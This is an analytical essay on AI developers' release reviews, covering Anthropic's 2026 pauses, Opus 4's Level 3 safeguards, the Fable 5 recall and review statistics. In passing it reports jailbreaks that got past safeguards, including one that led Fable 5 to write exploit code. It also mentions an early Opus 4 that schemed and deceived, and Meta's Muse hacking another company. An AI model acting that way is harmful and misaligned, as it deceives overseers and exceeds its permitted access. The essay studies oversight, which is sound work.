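In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for new laws to slow the development of AI and wrote that the company had begun to follow the same principles voluntarily (Amodei, 2026). Three of the company's steps each delayed a different stage of a model's life.

In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models needed.

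In the second case, Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

The third postponement was of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

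#### How press reports merged them

Several news reports combined the release pause and the training delay. Johnson writes that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks, but the passage he quotes gives no length for that pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a pause in the release and, in the next sentence, a six-week delay to training. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* report says the new Claude will be released in January, but the report's last paragraph correctly says that pre-training begins then.

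Other outlets treated the release pause and the training delay as separate decisions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, covers the pause first and then says that Anthropic has "also" pushed back early training. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* likewise treats the held-back releases as a separate matter.

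Counting Anthropic's six-week delay as a six-week postponement of a release makes the evidence for release review look stronger and more precise than it is. Nobody had reviewed the next model for release, because Anthropic had not started training it. The delay was a decision about how to prepare for the model. Amodei called it a proactive step and said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The release date may not move by six weeks, since Anthropic could save or lose time at later stages.

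The release pause is much more relevant, but it got less attention. Anthropic says it postponed launches because of a finding about a particular safeguard, which is how a release review should work. The passage omits the models' names, the original launch dates, any test scores and who made the decision. Anthropic also kept releasing some models. Scripps News reports that the company had updated its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable, in recent months. Amodei's description would fit a pause that delayed two models for a week or one that delayed many models for months.

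Anthropic may have had other reasons to delay launches, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to avoid trouble around its stock market debut. Records of the classifier tests would help show why it delayed them. The safety explanation would be hard to doubt if Anthropic had written down the required standard beforehand and released each postponed model soon after the classifiers met it.

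The limit on internal use shows some willingness to restrict a model that Anthropic's own staff wanted to use, but it may not have delayed any launch. Anthropic is also trying out a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more capable ones. According to Nolan, Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more powerful model in this way. A fixed wait gives testers time to find problems, but it applies whatever they find, so keeping to it would not show that anyone had weighed their findings.

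### Delay as a costly signal

Amodei called Anthropic's holds on commercial release and internal deployment "costly", and he claims more broadly that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The cost matters because outsiders cannot observe how much a company cares about safety. They can learn something about it from what economists call a costly signal, an action that a careless company would find too expensive to copy.

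The conditions for this are easy to write down. Let *c* be what a delay costs the developer in lost sales and lost ground to competitors. Let *b* be what it gains from looking careful, such as public trust, easier recruitment or friendlier regulators. And let *v* be the value that the developer itself places on making the world safer, which is zero for a developer that doesn't care. A careful developer will delay if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. A careless one will delay only if *b* alone is greater than *c*. The delay therefore tells the two apart only if

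*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

If a developer gains at least as much from looking careful as it loses by delaying a release, careful and careless developers will both delay, and outsiders won't be able to tell from the delay which kind they are dealing with.

Investors' reaction to the delay is awkward for Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports a rise of 8% to $99. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the time, so 7% is roughly $90 billion. If the announcement caused the rise and investors judged it correctly, Anthropic's owners gained from the delay, and a careless company would have had reason to delay too.

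This calculation has several limits. The essay covered much more than the delays, including proposals for laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Investors may also have been buying because of rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic did not confirm and some experts doubted. The shares were also new and very volatile. Scripps News reports that the company had reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so it had since lost about a third of that.

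The rise in the share price is also weak evidence of what Anthropic expected. The delay's value as a signal depends on what the company expected to gain and lose when it decided, and its leaders could not have been sure that investors would approve. They may even have expected the price to fall. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a competitor uses those weeks to overtake Anthropic, the harm will appear long after the share price has reacted to the delay.

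Anthropic probably had much to gain from looking careful, however. Nolan describes it as under attack from people who had once been its closest allies. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company, more than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day of its debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. A public delay was an obvious way to answer these critics.

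Amodei hopes for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better recruits, customers and press coverage, and others copy them to compete. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. If this strategy works, caution becomes profitable, and even careless developers would be cautious. That would be good for safety, but it would also make caution weaker evidence of anyone's motives.

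In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts Amodei's claim of sacrifice. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times outside pressure compels it to act in ways that are not obvious. This seems fair, and it suggests judging each delay separately instead of crediting the company with a general habit.

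A delay to a finished product is a better signal than a delay to pre-training, because a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales at once, whereas investors can hope the developer will make up lost training time later. Anthropic's pause in general releases could be a stronger signal than its six-week delay, but outsiders can't estimate what the pause cost because the company has not said which launches it postponed. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are easier to assess because customers can see which functions they did not get.

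A company also gives up little by mentioning a delay afterwards. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and the example helped his argument by implying that companies could restrain themselves. Meta did have grounds for concern. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists Muse among that summer's incidents because the model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. The delay may have been a response to this, but KTVU does not connect the two. Outsiders cannot check Zuckerberg's implied claim that Meta reviewed Muse seriously without the original launch date and the finding behind the decision.

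## Releases approved with conditions

A conditional approval is harder to judge than a delay because the developer still releases the model and may have planned the required safeguards long before the review.

Anthropic's May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 is an unusually well-documented case. Anthropic had prepared most of the model's extra protections before assessing it, so the review largely confirmed an existing plan. In June 2026, the US government also began to influence release conditions. It forced Anthropic to withdraw a model called Fable 5 three days after launch and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol to only a few partners at first.

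### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger protections

At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under Level 2, the baseline, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 adds defences against people who persistently try to misuse the model and against more capable thieves, such as organised criminals.

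A model needed Level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the launch that it also had to apply Level 3 to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below this threshold. Slow or inconclusive tests therefore led to more protection. If Level 3 applied only to models shown to have crossed the threshold, a company could avoid costly safeguards by testing badly.

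*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. It was better at tasks about acquiring viruses and at using tools, and its behaviour was more worrying when experts probed it. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons.

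Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though none of this proved that it had. The company kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched at the same time, at Level 2 because it had improved less and did not come near the threshold.

Anthropic called its use of Level 3 for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". It was precautionary because the company did not know whether the model needed the extra protection. Even so, its own rule required Level 3 because tests had not settled the question. The step was provisional because testing continued, and Anthropic said it might return to Level 2 if it found that the model was below the threshold.

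### What Level 3 added

Experts told Anthropic that a novice would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer dangerous questions across a whole subject, rather than trying to block every fact that anyone can look up.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of real-time misuse classifiers that block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Slower, more powerful programs search past conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It exempts some customers from the classifiers after checking who they are and why they need the exemption.

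Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, employees who want access to the weights need a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

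Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how well the classifiers worked. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four, who spent about 50 hours each on average, got answers to all eight. Anthropic used different, smaller classifiers for Opus 4, so the challenge is only indirect evidence about them. In an automated test using earlier attacks, the version intended for release blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older version that had held up against thousands of hours of human attempts. Testers still found a few jailbreaks that might have been effective, and Anthropic says it had a remedy for each.

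Whether these results were good enough depended on how Anthropic read its own standard. The policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, but acknowledged that others could read it more strictly. It expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That may be an acceptable risk, since a jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. But when a company interprets a loosely worded standard and also judges its own compliance, it has a lot of room to conclude that it complied.

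### How much Anthropic had prepared in advance

Anthropic began preparing Level 3 protections well before it assessed Opus 4. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model was safely below the threshold but expected a successor to come close. After that launch, it decided to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

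It then tested the Level 3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering rewards to outsiders who could get past them. Outside auditors examined an early design of the security controls and suggested improvements. Only the last round of tests used near-final versions of both the classifiers and the model.

The review of Opus 4 therefore seems to have confirmed the protections. Either an inconclusive result or a clearly dangerous one would have led to Level 3. The review could have changed the launch if it had found the new safeguards inadequate or the model dangerous enough to need Level 4, but Anthropic reports neither finding. The case has a clear finding but fails the third question of the four-question test because Anthropic had already scheduled the safeguards.

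The policy may still have had a large effect. Anthropic said it prepared the safeguards early both to have them ready before its policy might require them and to start learning how to improve them. If the policy prompted this work, it made Opus 4 safer without any reviewer having to object. Anthropic may also have timed the launch to fit the progress of the safeguards, in which case customers waited for them without knowing it. Internal schedules showing when the model and the safeguards were each ready would settle whether the safeguards delayed the launch.

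### The charge that Anthropic loosened its commitments

Lovely, a freelance journalist, accused Anthropic of dropping a promise it made in 2023, in the first version of its policy, to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. The company had wanted to know what the next level of danger looked like before it released a model at the current one. Lovely said the version of 14 May 2025, published shortly before the launch, did not define Level 4 as promised. Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out a need for Level 4 protections on Opus 4.

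Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for Level 4. Lovely accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds. He found the change described only in a marked-up document linked from the company's version history. Anthropic denied that it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, since the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

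Lovely is right that Anthropic should have announced the change more openly. The substantive criticism is weaker, because the company had thresholds for judging whether Opus 4 needed Level 4, even if outsiders had less detail with which to check that judgement. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 had reached Level 3. A drawback of provisional labels is that a company can take credit for the stronger protections while arguing that the promises attached to that level do not yet apply.

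Another reader pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the launch, and Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. Under the wording in force at launch, Level 3 did not have to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. This may be realistic, because a trusted insider is very hard to stop. But if Anthropic narrowed the requirement because it could not meet the old one in time, it changed the condition to suit the launch. Dated drafts of the policy would show whether it did.

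### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had warned in June that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold, and it was already building safeguards for them. As with Opus 4, the designation probably confirmed protections that the company had already planned.

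OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. Less than three weeks after launching it, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weights model, having concluded that it stayed below the High threshold even after harmful training. OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT agent because the agent runs on OpenAI's own servers. It could not monitor published weights in the same way, so classifying gpt-oss as High might have meant cancelling the release. The two decisions are consistent if the agent was simply more capable, which is likely. Still, a developer gives up much less by being cautious when the safeguards are ready and the product can launch anyway, so the ChatGPT agent decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution required it to refuse a release.

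### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. This is stronger evidence than the Opus 4 case in one respect, because Anthropic stated the condition two months before declaring that it had met it. But Anthropic did not publish a measure of "strong enough", so outsiders could not tell how close it was to meeting the condition.

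When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had deliberately made the classifiers overcautious so it could release Fable 5 quickly. For the time being, most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus 4.8, though fewer than 5% of all sessions were affected. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it could look for attacks. These conditions probably lost Anthropic some goodwill and sales, which suggests that it took the danger seriously.

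Some of the limits also protected Anthropic's business. Fable 5 hands over requests that look like attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Anthropic justifies this by the risk that others would release such a copy without safeguards. Fable 5 also limits help with building advanced AI. Anthropic gave a safety reason for this too, but critics suspected that it did not want to help competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The company originally planned not to tell users when this limit applied, but changed its mind after protests. Safeguards that a developer would have wanted anyway for business reasons are weaker evidence of careful review.

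#### The Commerce Department's order

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may supply to foreigners.

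The order did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 had then identified several software flaws and written code to show how an attacker could use one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, written while the models were still offline, instead traced the order to a technique that someone had posted on X.

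Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify a recall. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It had never claimed that the safeguards were perfect, and it thought no developer could make them perfect. It said governments would halt almost all launches if they recalled every model with such a narrow weakness. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

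On the public evidence, the recall looks like a strong response to a limited weakness, because that evidence does not show that people could easily get past the model's safeguards. Before the launch, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The government's concern still has a reasonable basis. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to offer publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get past them, the public version would carry much of the same danger. Officials may also have had evidence that they did not publish.

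#### The return to service

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the government could know who was using it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision.

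By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

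If that account is accurate, the government tested the original conditions and found them strong, yet the model returned only with additional ones. Officials may have thought the new classifier made an important difference, or the recall may have given them leverage to get commitments they already wanted. Either way, the extra conditions came from outside Anthropic, so they are not evidence that its own review can impose conditions. The episode is evidence that the government would not simply accept Anthropic's judgement about its own model.

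### The executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed several agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

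The period is at most 30 days and comes before the first limited release, although some reports describe it as 30 days before public release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts proposed 90 days and that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

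On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Citing Bloomberg, The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved customers one by one and calls this a step beyond the voluntary review in the executive order. TechSpot, citing The Information, says that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had raised concerns.

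The executive order's scheme cannot have governed this release because it did not exist yet. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, and OpenAI wrote that it was still helping the administration do so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

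The order probably influenced the release indirectly. It had introduced the idea that officials would see a model early and help choose its first users, which is close to what happened with Sol. The withdrawal of Fable 5 two weeks earlier may have mattered more. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's model offline, so it had good reason to agree to a formally voluntary request.

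OpenAI also gave its own safety reason. It had found that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was combining stronger safeguards with a phased release because such tests can miss things. But in the same post, it objected to this kind of government process becoming normal and said the process kept good tools from the people who needed them. The government's request therefore better explains the restricted list of customers, while OpenAI's own review may explain the stronger safeguards.

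OpenAI released Sol more widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved the wider release after further tests. When OpenAI announced the preview, it named no test that Sol had to pass before the restriction ended, so it is hard to say whether the extra time made the model safer or only reassured officials.

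### What makes a condition real

A real condition is specific enough for someone to tell when the developer has broken it. Fable 5 switches to an older model for cybersecurity requests, and GPT-6 Astra limits its cyber functions. Both conditions meet this test because customers can see them operating. A promise of "robust" safeguards meets it only if the developer says how many failures, and of what kind, would be too many.

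The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The scale would be more useful if developers set the highest acceptable score before a launch, when they do not yet have a particular finding to defend.

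Each condition also needs a named person who has to act when it fails. For Opus 4, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate any change that materially weakened the case for the safeguards, and take corrective action within 30 days. That duty is clear, but the same officer helps to approve releases and might be slow to admit that an approval was wrong. Responsibility for the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol was much less clear. White House offices reportedly raised the concerns, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the approval, and OpenAI ran the service.

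Somebody should then verify the condition before release, on the version customers will get. The final tests for Opus 4 did use near-final classifiers, but the largest human trial had used different ones. A reader of Lovely's article raised a similar problem with other tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, but Apollo did not get to confirm this.

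Finally, it must be possible to revoke permission for a release if a condition fails. In its 2025 report on the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic listed possible responses to serious weaknesses, such as stronger classifiers and larger rewards for finding jailbreaks. It described these as examples rather than commitments, and did not include withdrawing the model. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but again did not say when it would take a model offline. The June order showed that it can do so within hours when it has to. A developer can't take a model offline after publishing its weights, so it has to verify any conditions before the release.

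## Approval counts and what they can show

A developer could show how representative individual cases are by publishing how many releases its reviewers examined and how many they refused. Microsoft and Google have published the number examined without the number refused alongside it. The two numbers would still be hard to interpret together, because teams may fix faults before they apply.

### Microsoft's reviews

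Microsoft reviews AI products in two ways before release. Experts from across the company review how teams using generative AI plan to manage risk. A more specialised group, the Sensitive Uses team, examines any AI system that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant injury or restrict human rights.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, and the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019. Microsoft's account of its release decisions does not give the number of refusals, delays or withdrawals.

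It is also unclear what the 2,500 cases are. In different parts of the report, Microsoft describes them as cases submitted for guidance, reviews of features or products, and releases it assessed. A team can submit a product for guidance and then abandon it, so submissions may outnumber releases. If all 2,500 were releases, the count would leave out every product the reviewers stopped.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counted more than 1,300 cases in 2024, or about five for every working day. Few of these can have been like the launch of a major new model. The report said that more teams were upgrading the model behind an existing product or adding languages to it. Microsoft has since introduced a short set of factual questions that automatically directs each team to the requirements for its product.

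It makes sense to handle routine changes quickly, but including them in the approval rate can hide how reviewers treat difficult cases. For example, if 2,480 of 2,500 submissions are routine and all of those are approved, while reviewers refuse five of the other 20, the overall approval rate is 99.8%, even though reviewers refused a quarter of the submissions that needed serious thought.

The Sensitive Uses count is more useful because it leaves out most routine work. More than 30% of the cases in the latest year involved AI agents or similar tools that act with some independence, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. But these reviews usually end in a list of requirements, so a count of refusals would miss much of what the reviewers do.

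For example, the Sensitive Uses team set requirements for Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Microsoft left the feature off by default, and a draft cannot enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and signed it. Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's assistant, went through the same kind of review. Its developers added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices, which makes it harder to use the assistant to imitate a real person.

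These are specific limits, and customers can see some of them in effect. But an outsider would need to see each product team's plans from before it consulted the reviewers to know how much the review achieved. For example, a hospital would probably have insisted on a radiologist's signature even without the review.

Microsoft also publishes the share of sensitive cases that involve generative AI. It rose from nearly 70% in 2023, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, to 77% in 2024. This share doesn't measure how often reviewers approved what teams submitted. Microsoft claimed in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

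### Google's and Meta's reviews

Google's first count is still its most informative. In 2018 the company published its AI Principles, and six months later it reported that it had completed more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* reports that some of these reviews led Google to change its research on visual speech recognition. Business Insider quotes Google as saying it had held off "in a small number of product use-cases". One was a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their products.

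Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, said that "most of these cases" had aligned with the principles, according to WinBuzzer. This is close to an approval rate, but "most" could mean 60% or 99%. Google also said it was holding off on facial recognition until it had worked through important questions about technology and policy, so that decision was formally a delay without an end date.

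Google carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Most were of plans to build generative AI research models into products. Google says teams can address problems found in a review by adding safety filters or refining the model further. When its reviewers considered realistic generated images of people, they weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses and creators, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters.

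Google's undated post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* mentions "thousands" of reviews since 2019. If the 2023 total was only slightly above 500, Google did roughly 250 or fewer in 2022. It would then have needed several much busier years to reach even 2,000 by the end of 2023. The post may have been written after 2023, or Google may have counted different kinds of review.

The post also says that a team "can request" a review before launch, whereas the 2023 report describes reviews of all generative AI projects. If reviews are voluntary, the approval rate will be higher because teams with the most troubling products have a reason not to request a review.

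None of these counts shows how Google treats new frontier models. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A separate count of that forum's decisions would be much more relevant than a total that mixes new models with photo features and customer projects.

Meta has long had staff examine new features for risks such as harm to users' privacy. The best-known figure about these reviews is the share of risk assessments Meta planned to automate, which was up to 90% according to internal documents NPR reported on in May 2025. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

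The 90% figure is neither an approval rate nor a refusal rate. An automated review could be stricter than a tired employee, since it can block every product that fails a requirement. But it depends on what the questionnaire asks and how candidly the team answers. A team that wants a quick launch might describe a risky feature as routine, and then no human reviewer would see it. Microsoft's automatic sorting has the same weakness, which may be why the company added quality checks when it updated the system.

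### Early refusals at Google and IBM

Some companies have described individual refusals without publishing totals. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) describes several, based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud business for help using AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. But in October, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project. They concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending and could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other groups.

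A more senior Google panel of over a dozen top executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures connect facial expressions with different feelings. In 2021, another committee began to reconsider a service Google had offered since 2015 that sorted photographs of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, an IBM board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client that wanted facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board thought manual checks would work and intrude less on privacy.

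Microsoft's case was a conditional approval. Its reviewers spent more than two years debating software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample, and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft released the software in February 2021, but it checks that the person has consented, and trained staff must approve each purchase.

Google's credit decision is the most persuasive of these cases, because the company had a commercial interest in accepting the work. But it gave up only a client's proposal that it had considered for a few weeks, which is a smaller loss than cancelling a finished model. IBM's refusal is weaker evidence, because the company may already have been losing interest in facial recognition. Six months after the refusal, it announced that it was leaving the business.

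All these accounts come from officials who were responsible for the reviews and could choose which examples to offer. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters it was unrealistic to expect such committees to become truly independent and transparent. The cases show that reviewers at Google and IBM could refuse a project, but not how often they did.

### OpenAI's confidential record

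In late 2025, the Associated Press asked Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. He declined to answer, saying the committee's proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025).

If the committee keeps all its proceedings confidential, Kolter would have given the same answer whether it had stopped five releases or none. His silence therefore shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of whether the committee has ever objected.

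The case for confidentiality is weaker for totals. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee examined, delayed and changed without revealing what anyone said in a meeting. The company might reply that it launches so few major models that people could guess which one a single refusal referred to. It could reduce that problem by waiting a year or two to publish the totals.

Later events have not settled the question. The public learned in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether Kolter's committee played any part in the decision.

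### What twenty approvals can prove

Suppose a developer published a complete record, and its review body had approved all 20 models it examined. If the body has a chance *p* of refusing each model, and each decision is independent, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰.

To find the highest refusal rate that fits this record at 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

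(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

The twentieth root of 0.05 is about 0.861, so *p* is about 0.139. A body that refuses up to about one in seven models could plausibly have approved all 20.

The record may still favour one explanation over another. A near-automatic approver might refuse 0.5% of models, and a careful body 10%. If teams learn what the careful body objects to and fix most problems before they submit a model, it might refuse only 1%. The chance of approving 20 models in a row differs across these three cases.

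| Review body | Chance of refusing a model | Chance of 20 approvals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Near-automatic approver | 0.5% | 0.995²⁰ = 90.5% |
| Careful body, no pre-screening | 10% | 0.90²⁰ = 12.2% |
| Careful body, with pre-screening | 1% | 0.99²⁰ = 81.8% |

Without pre-screening, the 20 approvals favour the near-automatic approver by 90.5 to 12.2, or about 7.4 to 1. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 88% confident that the body approves almost automatically. With pre-screening, the approvals provide almost no evidence of this, because the ratio is 90.5 to 81.8, or about 1.1 to 1, and the same person's confidence should rise only to about 53%.

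A longer record would help, but it would take about 400 approvals without a refusal to favour the near-automatic approver over the pre-screened body by the same 7.4 to 1. No developer is likely to launch 400 major models soon. Microsoft reviews far more products than that, but many are variations on one another. Reviewers who have approved a product will probably approve a small update to it, so the second approval adds little information.

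A single refusal is much more informative. The careful body without pre-screening would refuse exactly one of 20 models about 27% of the time, compared with about 9% for the near-automatic approver, so one refusal in 20 would favour the careful body by about 3 to 1. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore outweigh many approvals, although one refusal in 200 reviews would fit the near-automatic approver far better.

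Even an exact refusal rate would not show how good the reviewers are at their job. If we ignore mistaken refusals of safe models, the rate has two parts:

refusal rate = share of submitted models with a serious fault × share of those faulty models that the body refuses

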